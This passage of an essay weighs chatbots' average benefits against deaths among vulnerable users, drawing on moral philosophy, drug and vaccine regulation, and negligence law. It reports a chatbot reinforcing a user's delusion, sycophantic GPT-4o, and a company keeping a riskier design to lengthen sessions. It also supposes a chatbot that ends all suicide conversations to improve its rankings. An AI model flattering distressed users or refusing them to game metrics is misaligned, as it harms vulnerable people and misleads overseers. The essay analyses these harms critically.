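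Frick makes the same point with a third vaccine. It protects 999,000 children completely and does nothing for the other 1,000, whom doctors can already identify by their genes. About as many children die as with the risky vaccine, but nobody can tell these 1,000 that the choice was in their interest. Rüger reports that Frick would instead choose the paralyzing vaccine, even though it leaves a million children with one working leg.

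The same thing can happen with chatbots. In the earlier example, 100,000 of the million users had a history of psychosis, and the chatbot increased deaths among them while reducing deaths among everyone else. Here are the figures as deaths per 100,000 users:

| Users | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 90 |
| Users with a history of psychosis | 200 | 350 |
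| Everyone else | 89 | 61 |

The chatbot lowers the average risk of death, so a user who knows only that she is one of the million has reason to welcome it. But a user with a history of psychosis has reason to refuse it, because it raises her risk by three-quarters and the benefit to other users does not compensate her.

These figures are invented, and nobody has shown that chatbots leave minors or people prone to psychosis worse off on average. The Human Line accounts can't establish that, and most of the young users in RAND's survey found the advice helpful. Still, the defense requires evidence about each of these groups, which an average across all users can't provide.

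The southerners had no choice about the volcano, but people can decline to use a chatbot. That choice matters a lot for a well-informed adult, but much less for a fourteen-year-old or for Dana after four nights without sleep.

A company might answer that it doesn't know which of its users are vulnerable. Frick makes some allowance for such ignorance. If a test could identify the children the vaccine won't protect but was very expensive, he would let doctors give the vaccine without testing, because there are justifiable limits on what they can be expected to spend. Rüger replies with a case in which the doctors have tested every child and learned that exactly 1,000 will get no protection, but a computer failure has erased the names. He can't see how losing the names makes the vaccine any more acceptable, since the same children will die.

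Even if Frick is right, he excuses a company's ignorance only when it would be hard to correct. Companies may struggle to find out a user's age or medical history, and asking everyone for psychiatric records would be a serious intrusion. But users often reveal the relevant facts in conversation. Dana described her delusion to the chatbot, and OpenAI's software reportedly flagged Adam's messages about self-harm. Once a company has such information, it can't justify the chatbot's next reply by how an average user would be likely to fare.

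Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, proposes roughly that regulators should permit a risky activity that benefits society only if it can be expected to leave nobody worse off. Regulators can impose strict safety standards to help the activity meet that condition. For chatbots, this might mean keeping the product for most people and changing how it responds to those at higher risk.

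The result then depends on how finely a regulator divides the users. With perfect knowledge, each of the 300 people who die would be in a group of one with terrible prospects, and no risky product could pass. If all million users were put in one group, the average would again hide the southerners' prospects. The most reasonable division uses the differences a company knows about or could discover without too much expense or intrusion on users' privacy. More differences will count as detection improves, so a company that could defend its product one year might not be able to defend it the next.

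### Named victims and unnamed survivors

Adam Raine's name and photograph are public, and his father testified before Congress. If ChatGPT has prevented suicides, almost nobody can name the people it saved. *Identified versus Statistical Lives*, a 2015 collection edited by Glenn Cohen, Norman Daniels and Nir Eyal, is about this difference. An identified life is that of a particular person known to be in danger, while a statistical life is one that somebody expects to save within a group without knowing whose it will be. People will often spend far more to rescue one trapped miner than to prevent several deaths in future accidents, and defenders of chatbots can reasonably suspect that the same instinct distorts this debate.

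Frick argues that the instinct is sometimes right. In an example that Rüger discusses, a miner called Jones is trapped and will die unless his employer pays for an expensive rescue. The same money could pay for safety work that would reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 future workers. The safety work would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones, because Jones faces certain death and each future worker's risk would fall by only two percentage points.

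With 1,000 future workers, the safety work would save about 20 lives, and Frick concedes that rescuing Jones instead would go too far. He would limit his own theory by adding a concern for the total loss of life. Rüger objects that a theory isn't worth much if it has to be supplemented whenever it gives the wrong answer. In the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University, the speaker takes a different approach to a similar choice, between curing one patient and vaccinating many people at risk. The speaker argues that contractualists who reason properly would not favor the cure if vaccinating would save more lives.

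For Frick, Jones has the stronger claim to rescue because of the danger he is in when somebody decides whether to help him, not because of fame. The defenders are right that Adam was one of hundreds of millions of users when he started using ChatGPT for geometry, and that his name becoming public after he died does not make his death count for more than the death of someone no reporter has heard of.

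But by April 2025, if the family's account is accurate, OpenAI's system was exchanging messages with a particular boy, Adam, who had said he wanted to die. Releasing a chatbot is mostly a decision about statistical lives, but replying to someone who has just described a suicide plan is a decision about an identified person, like Jones. Adam's case is easier than Jones's because steering him toward his parents would have taken nothing from someone asking ChatGPT for a recipe, while rescuing Jones takes money away from the safety of 100 other miners.

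### Can good done to some people cancel a wrong done to others?

Suppose the company admits that its reply to Dana was wrong, but points to the 5,000 people it helped. Thomas Foerster discusses this kind of reasoning in *Moral Offsetting* (2019), using examples such as a person who eats meat and tries to make up for it by donating to an animal charity. In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (2022), Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity ask whether someone who takes an excessive risk with other people's safety can make it permissible by reducing risk by the same amount elsewhere. They answer that this works only in some cases.

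Carbon offsetting shows how a benefit could make up for a harm. If a traveler's flight emits a ton of carbon dioxide and she really has another ton removed from the air, everyone faces much the same climate as if she had stayed at home, so nobody can complain of extra risk. A driver who speeds past a school every morning and pays for a crossing guard in another town may well prevent more accidents than he causes, but the guard doesn't make the children at the first school any safer. The company is like the driver, because comforting 5,000 other people did nothing to protect Dana.

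The safer version would have comforted the same 5,000 people. But even if it would have helped fewer, a rule that let good deeds excuse wrongs would have strange results. It would excuse a surgeon who had saved a thousand patients for operating drunk on the next one.

Helping other people is not an excuse either. Someone who has done wrong may deserve less blame because they could not have known better, were under severe pressure or had no real control over what they did. A company might have such an excuse if no reasonable testing would have revealed how its chatbot behaved, but this does not depend on how many other users the chatbot helped.

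### Consequentialists and avoidable harm

Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences, usually judged by adding up everyone's well-being. They see no deep difference between causing a death and failing to prevent one. If a chatbot would save 400 people but cause 300 others to die, and the only alternative were no chatbot at all, they would want it released. They would think Taurek's coin flip a terrible way to decide.

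She is much harder to satisfy when there are other options, because she compares an act with everything else the agent could have done. If a maker released the worse of two designs, as in the earlier example, she would not be satisfied that it was better than no chatbot. She would also ask whether the company could have kept the chatbot from only the 100,000 users with a history of psychosis. If so, 200 of them would have died instead of 350, and total deaths would have been 750 instead of 900, which means the company could have saved 250 lives rather than 100.

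When a safer reply was available and would not have harmed other users, as in Dana's case, the dispute about numbers hardly matters. Parfit and Scanlon could both condemn the reply, though only Parfit would do so by counting the people affected. Philosophers disagree mainly about safeguards that protect some people but leave others worse off. A chatbot that ended every conversation about suicide might protect a few users from dangerous replies and leave many more with nobody to talk to. Consequentialists would ask how many people are in each group and how badly each would fare. Followers of Foot would care whether the company injures the few or merely fails to help the many, and would accept a somewhat worse overall outcome to avoid injuring anyone.

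### The debt left by a justified act

Finally, suppose the company did everything right, in that no safer design existed and every group of users could expect to benefit, but somebody was still badly harmed. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg described a similar case in a 1978 essay on euthanasia and the right to life. A backpacker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin, eats the owner's food and burns his furniture to keep warm. He would have died otherwise, and nobody thinks he should have stayed outside, but almost everybody thinks he owes the owner for the furniture. Feinberg took this to show that the owner kept his property right during the storm, and that the backpacker owes him compensation for infringing it, even though the infringement was justified.

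The cabin owner was certain to lose his furniture, but most chatbot users will lose nothing. Endörfer asks what we owe people when we put them at risk of harm. His example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm when a piece of an aircraft falls on him. Ten million people live under flight paths as Jeb does, each with a one in a million chance of such an injury, so about ten will be injured. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. The people who benefit from air travel could pay each victim that sum afterward, or pay all ten million people 50 cents each in advance and nothing more.

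Either plan should cost about $5 million and be worth an average of 50 cents to each person at risk. If prospects are all that matter, Jeb has no complaint about the advance payment. Endörfer calls this callous, and it is hard to disagree. One reply is that people fear large losses and would rather be insured against them, but he points out that a large enough advance payment would still persuade them to give up the insurance, and Jeb would be just as badly off afterward.

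If a chatbot company told Dana she had already received her share, a helpful product with good odds, it would be offering her the 50 cents. She may have had no objection to the product's release, and the company may have been right to release it. She still lost her job, and the people who gained from the product did not. Parfit reaches a similar conclusion about a rescue service that will always save five people before David. He doesn't think the rescuer should flip a coin, but asking David to pay for the service would be unfair, so he thinks that "the five should pay David's share". Governments follow much the same principle when they compensate the rare victims of recommended vaccines.

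The principle works best for losses that money can repair. Dana's wages and hospital bills are like the cabin owner's furniture, and paying for them puts her back roughly where she was. Endörfer counts death among the harms that nobody can compensate, so on his ex post view a promise of payment can make it acceptable to risk Dana's wages but not to risk a life. A company that expects its product to cause deaths would have to justify them by the deaths the product prevents. If it can, it may still owe something to a dead user's family for their own loss, but it cannot compensate the person who died.

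## How does medicine weigh benefit to many patients against harm to one?

Doctors prescribe drugs knowing that a few patients will have a dangerous reaction, and regulators allow it because the drugs help many more. Net benefit is therefore a reason to offer a treatment, but conditions apply, and fault for harm to a patient is judged separately. Anyone who defends chatbots by comparing them to medicines also needs to explain how well chatbots meet those conditions.

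### The patient in the room

Clinical ethics is about what a doctor or therapist owes each patient. In the Declaration of Geneva, a modern successor to the Hippocratic oath, physicians promise to put the health and well-being of "my patient" first. A psychiatrist who gives someone the wrong drug can't excuse the mistake by saying that her other patients are doing well. In public-health ethics, the standard for a policy is its effect on a whole population, including who bears the risks. Officials deciding whether to recommend a vaccine can't examine everyone who will get it, so they compare the illness it should prevent with the injuries it may cause.

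Most treatments are judged both for patients in general and for each individual patient. For *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being*, Cooper, Guridi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 experts about what responsible design would mean for chatbots that people use for emotional support. One of them, a psychiatric nurse practitioner, gave the example of lamotrigine, a bipolar disorder drug with about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious and sometimes fatal skin reaction. Regulators accepted that risk for patients in general, which allows her to prescribe the drug, but she still has to decide whether it suits each patient. She discusses the risk with them, explaining that "a low percentage chance of a high-severity side effect may be preferable". Doctors also raise the dose slowly to make the reaction less likely, and tell patients to report any rash.

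The experts disagreed about whether a chatbot's benefits to many users could justify a deadly risk to a few. Most of those from medicine, health policy and health technology thought the benefits could, as long as users knew about the risk. The doubters came mainly from ethics and human-centered design. One was a researcher who had founded a health-technology company. She or he cited a teenager's suicide linked to the chatbot service Character.AI and asked whether "for most people, it's fine" was the best anyone could do.

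The experts who said yes were thinking of something like a breakthrough drug, which can cure a severe, otherwise untreatable illness. No chatbot has been shown to do that. The best trials so far have found an improvement of a few points on a depression questionnaire, and a regulator would accept much less risk for that benefit.

### What a drug has to pass

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works for a particular condition and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The evidence normally includes randomized trials. Approval for one group of patients doesn't carry over to another. Many antidepressants are on the market for adults, but only two have FDA approval for depression in children and adolescents, according to *In Defense of the Boxed Warning* (Stone, Mosholder and Hammad, 2026).

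Trials miss rare harms, so monitoring continues after a drug goes on sale. According to the FDA (2006), investigation of a link between antidepressants and suicide began in 1990, when the Harvard psychiatrist Martin Teicher and his colleagues described six depressed adults who, they believed, had become suicidal because of Prozac. Six cases couldn't prove that, and the patients were already depressed. But Prozac's manufacturer reanalyzed its trials, and the FDA reviewed the reports of side effects it had received. Neither treated the number of people Prozac had helped as a reason not to investigate. The Human Line Project's 185 accounts are about as good a reason to investigate chatbots, though they are also about as weak as evidence that chatbots caused the harm.

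If new evidence makes a drug look worse, regulators can require a warning, restrict who gets the drug or take it off the market. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, shows how much a drug's safety can depend on the conditions of its use. In 1975 several Finnish patients died after it destroyed their white blood cells, and its maker withdrew it in a number of countries. The FDA approved it in 1989 for people whom other drugs had not helped, on condition that they had regular blood tests, which let doctors stop treatment before the reaction became fatal. The agency later approved it for reducing suicidal behavior in schizophrenia. In 2025 the FDA ended the program that tied each prescription to a blood test, partly because it was keeping patients from getting the drug.

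General-purpose chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people without any trial of how they affect users in distress. US law allows this because it regulates a product as a medical device only if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness. Otherwise the product counts as consumer technology, which has much lighter rules. Cooper and colleagues describe how Woebot, a therapy chatbot that had operated in more than 120 countries, shut down while its maker was seeking FDA approval. It closed partly because the FDA had not worked out how to regulate it and partly because of competition from chatbots whose makers had not sought approval. Woebot might have failed the FDA's tests anyway, but a system in which companies do better by avoiding the tests is hard to defend as medicine's way of weighing risks.

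Researchers have not filled the gap. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling*, a March 2026 review, covers 20 studies. Three briefly mentioned possible harms, and none systematically tested whether the chatbot was safe for high-risk users. One good trial would not settle the matter for long, because a company can change its chatbot overnight, whereas a tablet's chemical stays the same. A short trial could also miss the minority of users who, according to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), drift toward delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks.

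Requiring a clinical trial for everything that cheers people up would be unreasonable. *Digital Mental Health Tools and AI Therapy Chatbots* reports that about 20,000 mental-health apps already used AI by 2021. Cooper and colleagues suggest that some chatbots are more like nutritional supplements, which guarantee little benefit and should carry little risk. But a company that defends its product by pointing to lives saved is claiming the benefits of a medicine, so it can't fairly ask to be held to a supplement's standard of proof.

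### The 2004 antidepressant warning

*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a June 2026 review, points out that chatbots can fail to prevent a suicide and can also contribute to one, and claims that this has "no analog in prior human clinical practice". But antidepressants are a close analog. Doctors prescribe them for depression, which often brings suicidal thoughts, and they seem to cause such thoughts in some young people.

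The FDA pooled 24 trials of nine antidepressants in more than 4,400 children and adolescents. PsychiatryOnline's *Text of Black-Box Warning* (2004) reports that over 4 to 16 weeks, about 4% of those on a drug and 2% of those on a placebo had suicidal thoughts or behavior, which the FDA called suicidality. No one in the trials died by suicide. In October 2004 the agency ordered a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on every antidepressant.

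The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Stone and colleagues, two of whom contributed research to the FDA's original deliberations, note that the margin of error for the doubled risk ran from 1.28 to 2.98 times the placebo risk. Critics answer that the trials were never designed to measure suicidality and that most of the drugs showed no clear effect when analyzed separately. The second objection is weak, because a single drug's trials contain too few cases to show much, which is why the FDA pooled them. A fairer complaint is that Wellbutrin also carries the boxed warning, although the FDA found no suicidal thoughts in that drug's trials.

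The FDA then asked for the adult data. In 372 trials with 99,231 adults, those under 25 had 2.3 times the odds of a suicide attempt on an antidepressant as on a placebo. Between 25 and 64 the drugs made no overall difference, and from 65 they lowered the odds. An average over all adults would have hidden the danger to the youngest, as it did in the invented figures about users with a history of psychosis. The FDA extended its warning to young adults in 2007.

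The FDA still allowed doctors to prescribe antidepressants to young people. Its warning told prescribers to "balance this risk with the clinical need", to watch patients closely at the start of treatment and to tell families what to look for. FDA researchers said in MDedge that untreated depression in children can have serious consequences too. Stone and colleagues explain that the warning had to be prominent because a doctor whose patient gets worse in the first weeks may assume that the drug is too weak and raise the dose, when the drug is the cause.

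Nobody is in a position to catch that mistake with a chatbot. A person who feels worse after a week of late-night conversations may talk to the chatbot more, as Adam Raine's parents say he did. OpenAI's software reportedly flagged hundreds of his messages, but no prescriber was responsible for asking whether ChatGPT was part of the problem.

### Weighing the drugs' benefits against their risks

Deciding whether the drug is worth taking requires knowing its benefits as well as its harms. Bridge and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical response and risk for reported suicidal ideation and suicide attempts*, compared the two using 27 trials in people under 19. They calculated how many patients doctors would have to treat for one more to improve than would have on a placebo. The improvement rates in the table come from NEJM Clinician's *Slightly increased risk for suicidal ideation with antidepressant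 use*.

| Condition | Improved on a drug | Improved on a placebo | Patients treated for one more to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 61% | 50% | 10 |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 52% | 32% | 6 |
| Other anxiety disorders | 69% | 39% | 3 |

Across all three conditions, one more patient had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide for every 143 treated, though the true figure could be from 77 to 1,000. This risk is smaller than in the FDA's analysis (4% against 2%) because Bridge and colleagues used a somewhat different set of trials and averaged them differently. Again there were no suicides.

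If doctors treat 1,000 depressed adolescents, these estimates imply that the drug helps about 110 who would not have improved on a placebo and adds about nine cases of suicidal thoughts or attempts. Bridge and colleagues concluded that the benefits appear to be much greater than the risks. Menkes, Mansfield and Jureidini (2008) questioned that conclusion on methodological grounds in *Antidepressants in children*. Even if the estimates are right, a ratio of twelve to one counts an improved depression score and a suicide attempt equally, which few parents would do.

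The answer also depends on the patient's diagnosis and the severity of the illness. In the table, the case for treatment is stronger for anxiety than for depression, so a doctor needs a diagnosis before she can use it. Stone and colleagues argue that a severely depressed patient may have enough to gain to justify the risk, while in milder cases the drug is more likely to cause suicidal thoughts than the illness is. A doctor who has examined two adolescents can therefore use the same trials to reach a different decision for each.

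A general-purpose chatbot has no diagnosis to go on, and its maker offers much the same product to suicidal users as to everyone else. The chatbot could at least ask users whether they are thinking about suicide. Clinicians in the Cooper study called it "non-negotiable" that any chatbot people use for emotional support should properly assess suicide risk and guarantee a referral to clinical care.

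None of these figures shows how many deaths antidepressants prevent or cause among young people. *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, by the psychiatrists Dawson and Pies (2026), reviewed 13 studies, most of which followed individual patients rather than whole populations. It found that the drugs appear to protect adults, and it found no increase in suicide deaths among the young. But most large industry trials exclude actively suicidal people, as chatbot trials often do. Studies of ordinary patients have the opposite problem, because doctors give antidepressants to the people who are already most ill. Researchers still disagree about the drugs' effect on young people after decades of trials and prescription records, so confident claims about the lives chatbots save seem premature.

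### Did the warning cost lives?

Warnings can also do harm if they frighten people away from a treatment that would have helped. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, looked for this effect in the records of 11 US health plans covering about 2.5 million adolescents and young adults. By the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31% below its pre-warning trend among adolescents, 24% below among young adults, and 14.5% below among people aged 30 to 64, whom the warnings did not cover.

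Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers used as a stand-in for suicide attempts, were 21.7% higher than expected among adolescents and 33.7% higher among young adults. These increases amount to about 77 extra poisonings among 2.5 million people. Suicide deaths did not change in any age group.

Such poisonings are a poor stand-in for suicide attempts. Lu and colleagues cite research in which about 80% of the poisonings were suicide attempts, but these made up only 38% of all attempts. The psychiatrist Mark Olfson, quoted by PsychiatryOnline (2014), thought that most of the poisonings were not suicide attempts and that growing misuse of stimulants might explain the rise. When Lu and colleagues counted poisonings with any drug, the increase among adolescents shrank to 13.9% and the increase among young adults disappeared. In a letter quoted by the BMJ, three other researchers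 saw "no increase in suicide attempts or deaths in young people" after the warnings.

Some of the same researchers later made a much bigger claim, estimating in an article carried by RiverBender, a local news site, that there were almost 6,000 additional suicides among young Americans between 2005 and 2010. Stephen Soumerai, the senior researcher, told Psychiatric News in *Youth Suicides Increased After FDA Required Antidepressant Warnings* (2020) that the warnings had spread "fear and stigma" among young people, parents and clinicians. In *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), Soumerai and colleagues reviewed 34 studies and kept the 11 with the strongest designs. They concluded that after the warnings, young people got less mental-health care, and poisonings and suicides rose markedly. Only one of the 11 studies checked whether doctors monitored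 patients more closely, as the FDA had wanted, and it found no sign that they did.

Stone and colleagues reply that the timing is wrong. Youth prescribing fell by 20% between early 2005 and the end of 2007, and suicides fell too, by 46% among girls aged 10 to 14 and by 13% among boys aged 15 to 19. The drop among younger girls is less impressive than it looks, because their own table shows that the starting year, 2004, was unusually bad for these girls. By 2007 the rate was only slightly below that of 2003. Still, suicides did not rise while prescribing was falling, which they should have done if lower prescribing was killing young people in large numbers.

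Prescribing returned to its 2004 level in 2011 and kept growing. The steep rise in girls' suicides began around 2013, when more young people were taking antidepressants than before the warning. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) and *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* also reject the claim that the warning raised youth suicide. In a commentary on *Duty to Warn*, Goodman and Storch (2020) praise Spielmans and colleagues for admitting that their evidence, too, is mostly correlational. Goodman had chaired the FDA committee whose hearings led to the warning.

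The argument resumed this year with the Cato Institute's *A Tragic Unintended Consequence*, in which Khan, Arora and Prasad blamed the warning for an increase in youth suicide. In a follow-up for Cato, the article's defenders suggest that the effect was delayed because pharmacies kept dispensing bottles with the old label. That doesn't fit the abrupt drop in antidepressant use that Lu and colleagues found. Both sides also cite Europe, where youth suicide has mostly held steady or fallen. Khan's side emphasizes that Europe has no boxed warning, while Stone's side emphasizes that European labels advise against giving most of these drugs to minors, so the comparison does little to settle the dispute.

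The warning, or the publicity around it, probably reduced treatment for several years, although Stone and colleagues attribute some of the drop to drug companies cutting their advertising. Nobody has established that the warning led to deaths. Khan's side concedes that cause is hard to establish here, and proposes moving the warning to a less prominent part of the label and observing the effects. By contrast, *Antidepressants* (2026), from Britain's regulator, the MHRA, announces a new boxed warning in the leaflets for patients of every age, along with a card and, from 2027, a second leaflet on benefits and risks. Patients and bereaved families had complained that the existing leaflets didn't make the risk of suicidal thoughts clear enough. The regulator also tells patients not to stop taking their medicine without speaking to a professional, which should limit the kind of harm Soumerai fears.

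Safety measures for chatbots deserve the same scrutiny. A banner warning suicidal users not to rely on a chatbot might send some of them to a doctor and leave others with no one to talk to. A company that adds such a banner should find out which happens more often, and the FDA's experience suggests deciding how to measure this before the banner appears.

### Paying the people vaccines injure

Vaccination is a clear case of medicine accepting harm to a few people for the sake of many. Officials recommend vaccines for healthy children, knowing that a very small number will have a serious reaction. The United States compensates families when this happens. Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. The program uses a small tax on each dose to pay for medical care, lost earnings and suffering. Families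 don't have to show that the manufacturer or the doctor did anything wrong. In return, the law protects manufacturers from most lawsuits.

The program has paid billions of dollars, with roughly one award for every million doses. It treats the decision to vaccinate and the debt to an injured child as separate matters, so a payment is not an admission that vaccination was a mistake. The backpacker's debt for the cabin owner's furniture was likewise separate from the decision to use it.

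The history of the polio vaccine adds the further condition that no safer alternative would do. The oral vaccine contained a weakened live virus and paralyzed about one person for every 2.4 million doses distributed in the United States. That risk was easy to accept when polio was paralyzing thousands of people a year. After 1979 the virus no longer spread naturally in the country, and the vaccine caused most of the few remaining cases. Although the oral vaccine had done great good overall, the United States switched in 2000 to an injected vaccine that contains only killed virus and can't cause polio.

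A no-fault fund for people harmed by chatbots would be attractive for the same reasons, but it would be harder to run. Dana would not need to prove that anyone was careless, but she would still have to show that the chatbot caused her breakdown. The vaccine program makes this easier with a table of recognized injuries and time limits. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus shot, for example, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it. Nobody could write such a table today for a suicide that follows months of conversations. But some vaccine claims also fall outside the table, and many of those are settled without an official finding about the cause, so uncertainty alone need not rule out a fund.

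Vaccine makers also got their protection for products that regulators had tested and continued to monitor. A chatbot company that asked for the same protection without the testing would be asking for better terms than vaccine makers got.

The case for public compensation is also weaker for chatbots than for vaccines. Someone who gets vaccinated protects the people around her as well as herself, so the public owes her something if the vaccine harms her. Most people use a chatbot for their own benefit, so if anyone owes Dana compensation, it is more plausibly the company and its paying customers than taxpayers.

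### A good record and one bad operation

If a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient, the hospital investigates that operation. Her excellent survival rate might be a reason to let her keep operating, but it does not show whether anyone counted the sponges. A death does not prove negligence either, because some patients die after faultless surgery. Malpractice cases are also about the care that the individual patient received.

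Working out who was at fault can be harder. For much of the last century hospitals tended to blame the doctor or nurse who made the final mistake. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human* argued that most errors come from badly designed systems. If two drugs come in nearly identical vials, a tired nurse will eventually pick up the wrong one, and firing her won't stop her replacement from doing the same. Staff who fear punishment also hide mistakes that others could learn from.

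The physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost accepted most of this in a 2009 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but thought that "no blame" had gone too far. Their main example was hand-washing. They thought that a doctor who forgets once needs a better system, but that doctors who keep ignoring the rule after the hospital has explained it, put a dispenser at every door and begun checking should face penalties such as a short suspension. They considered blame appropriate when the danger is serious, the precaution is known to work and the hospital has made it easy to take.

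The reply Dana got came from a model, its instructions and the conversation so far, and someone else in her state would probably have got something similar. It therefore makes little sense to call it an isolated slip, like a tired nurse's mistake. Focusing on the system still leaves the company responsible, because the company built it. The company's conduct also fits Wachter and Pronovost's conditions for blame, since it had tested a safer version and chosen not to use it.

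A surgeon with a bad habit harms her own patients, and a colleague may notice, but a fault in a chatbot can reach everyone who uses it because they all share one design. When OpenAI made GPT-4o too sycophantic in April 2025, the change affected a vast number of conversations at once. A correction can spread just as fast, so a company has less excuse for leaving a known fault in place than a hospital that has to retrain its staff one at a time.

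Cooper and colleagues warn that chatbots built to serve everyone "risk being accountable to no one". They contrast a primary care provider, who must make sure a treatment works or refer the patient elsewhere, with a yoga instructor, who guarantees no health benefit. Makers of general-purpose chatbots promise about as much as the yoga instructor, but some users rely on the chatbots as they would on a doctor. The makers know this, because they publish estimates of how many users talk about suicide.

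### When doctors avoid the sickest patients

An alternative to having someone review each case is to publish results and let patients choose. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and by surgeon. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but no adjustment can account for everything a surgeon sees at the bedside. A surgeon worried about her ranking could therefore improve it either by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die.

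Some surgeons seem to have turned patients away. In a survey of Pennsylvania heart surgeons published in 1996, 63% said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill. *Is More Information Better?*, a 2003 article by the economist David Dranove and three colleagues, compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those elsewhere. After the report cards appeared, bypass surgery shifted toward healthier patients, and sicker patients did worse. The article concluded that the policy had done more harm than good, at least in the short run. But another group of researchers found that deaths after bypass surgery in New York had fallen faster than in the country as a whole, with no sign that elderly patients were losing access.

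Ranking chatbots by the number of suicides among their users would create the same temptation, but a stronger one. A surgeon has to refuse patients one at a time, while a company could make its chatbot end every conversation in which someone mentions wanting to die. Its figures might improve because those users would go elsewhere or give up on finding help, and the ranking would not show what happened to them.

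Regulators could reduce the temptation to turn people away by testing every chatbot with the same simulated users. A company couldn't choose whom its product talks to in these tests, and clinicians could mark an abrupt refusal as a failure, just as they would a dangerous reply. For real users, a regulator would need to follow the people a chatbot turned away as well as those it kept talking to.

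## Do chatbot makers owe users in distress a duty of care?

Most of the families' lawsuits against chatbot companies include a claim of negligence. Under US law, the families must show that the company owed the injured person a duty of care, that it breached this duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would have, and that the breach caused an injury the law compensates. No court doubts that surgeons owe their patients a duty of care, but someone who sues a chatbot company may have to establish that duty before anything else.

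Dana could easily prove her losses, and a jury might well find a breach, since the company had tested a safer version and kept the old one to make sessions longer. She would have more trouble proving that the chatbot, rather than four nights without sleep, put her in the hospital. But a jury would hear none of this unless a judge first ruled that the company owed her a duty. Judges often decide that early, from the complaint alone, assuming that every allegation is true. If the judge finds no duty, the negligence claim fails, however careless the company was.

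### The duty to be careful in what one does

Most of the lawsuits against OpenAI are in California, where the default rule favors the injured person. Section 1714 of the state's 1872 Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care". A driver owes that care to pedestrians she has never met, and a toymaker to children whose parents bought the toy secondhand.

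Courts sometimes make exceptions, and *Rowland v. Christian* (1968) lists what they should consider. James Rowland was a guest in Nancy Christian's apartment when a cracked faucet handle broke and badly injured his hand. She had complained to her landlord about the handle but had not warned Rowland. Older law required little care from a host toward a guest, but the California Supreme Court refused to apply it. A court that wants to depart from the ordinary duty, it held, should ask:

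- how foreseeable the harm was, and how certain it is that the plaintiff was injured
- how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to the injury, and how blameworthy that conduct was
- whether liability would help prevent future harm
- how much a duty would burden the defendant, and how it would affect the community
- whether insurance against the risk is available and affordable

Courts apply these factors to a whole category of cases, so a judge would ask whether chatbot companies in general can foresee that careless design will injure users in distress, rather than whether OpenAI could have foreseen Adam Raine's death. They plainly can, since OpenAI publishes estimates of how many users show signs of planning suicide. A company has a better argument about the duty's effects on the community, because a duty that made chatbots refuse to discuss suicide could hurt other users.

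The closest California precedent is about social media. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl considered claims that platforms had harmed children through features designed to keep them scrolling. She rejected the product-liability claims because she did not think the platforms were products, but she allowed negligence claims to proceed. In her view, the companies owed their users ordinary care in how they designed and ran the platforms. Other trial judges are free to disagree. The duty also has limits. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a state appeals court upheld a ruling that four school districts could not sue the platforms for negligence over children's mental health.

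### No general duty to rescue

Philippa Foot's distinction between injuring people and failing to help them has a close counterpart in law. A man who sees a stranger drowning and could throw her a rope at no risk to himself usually has no legal duty to help her, unless he pushed her in. California still follows this rule, though many people find it shocking.

In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), three athletes whose coach had sexually abused them as teenagers sued the US Olympic Committee and USA Taekwondo, which governs the sport. The California Supreme Court held that a defendant who did not create a danger has no duty to protect people from it without a specific ground, such as a special relationship. Courts can use the *Rowland* factors to limit an existing duty, but not to create one. USA Taekwondo had a special relationship with the coach, and the Olympic Committee did not.

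If a judge sees a family's case as a failure to rescue, the family could show that the suicide was foreseeable and that a cheap precaution would have prevented it, and still lose because the company had no duty to take the precaution.

### Therapists and pastors

The best-known special relationship is between therapist and patient. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained Poddar, but nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state supreme court held that a therapist who knows or should know that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

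*Bellah v. Greenson* (1978) applied that relationship to suicide. Tammy Bellah died by suicide while in the care of a psychiatrist, Daniel Greenson, and her parents argued that he should have warned them. The appeals court refused to require such warnings when only the patient is in danger, largely because patients need to speak in confidence. But it accepted that a psychiatrist must take reasonable steps to prevent a patient's suicide. The parents lost because they had sued too late.

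Ten years later, in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state supreme court refused to extend that duty to people who are not therapists. Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old member of Grace Community Church in Los Angeles, had received counseling from its pastors. After he survived a suicide attempt, he told two of them in the hospital that he was sorry it had failed, and they did not tell his doctors. He died by suicide soon after his discharge. His parents argued that the pastors should have done more to get him to professionals who could prevent his death.

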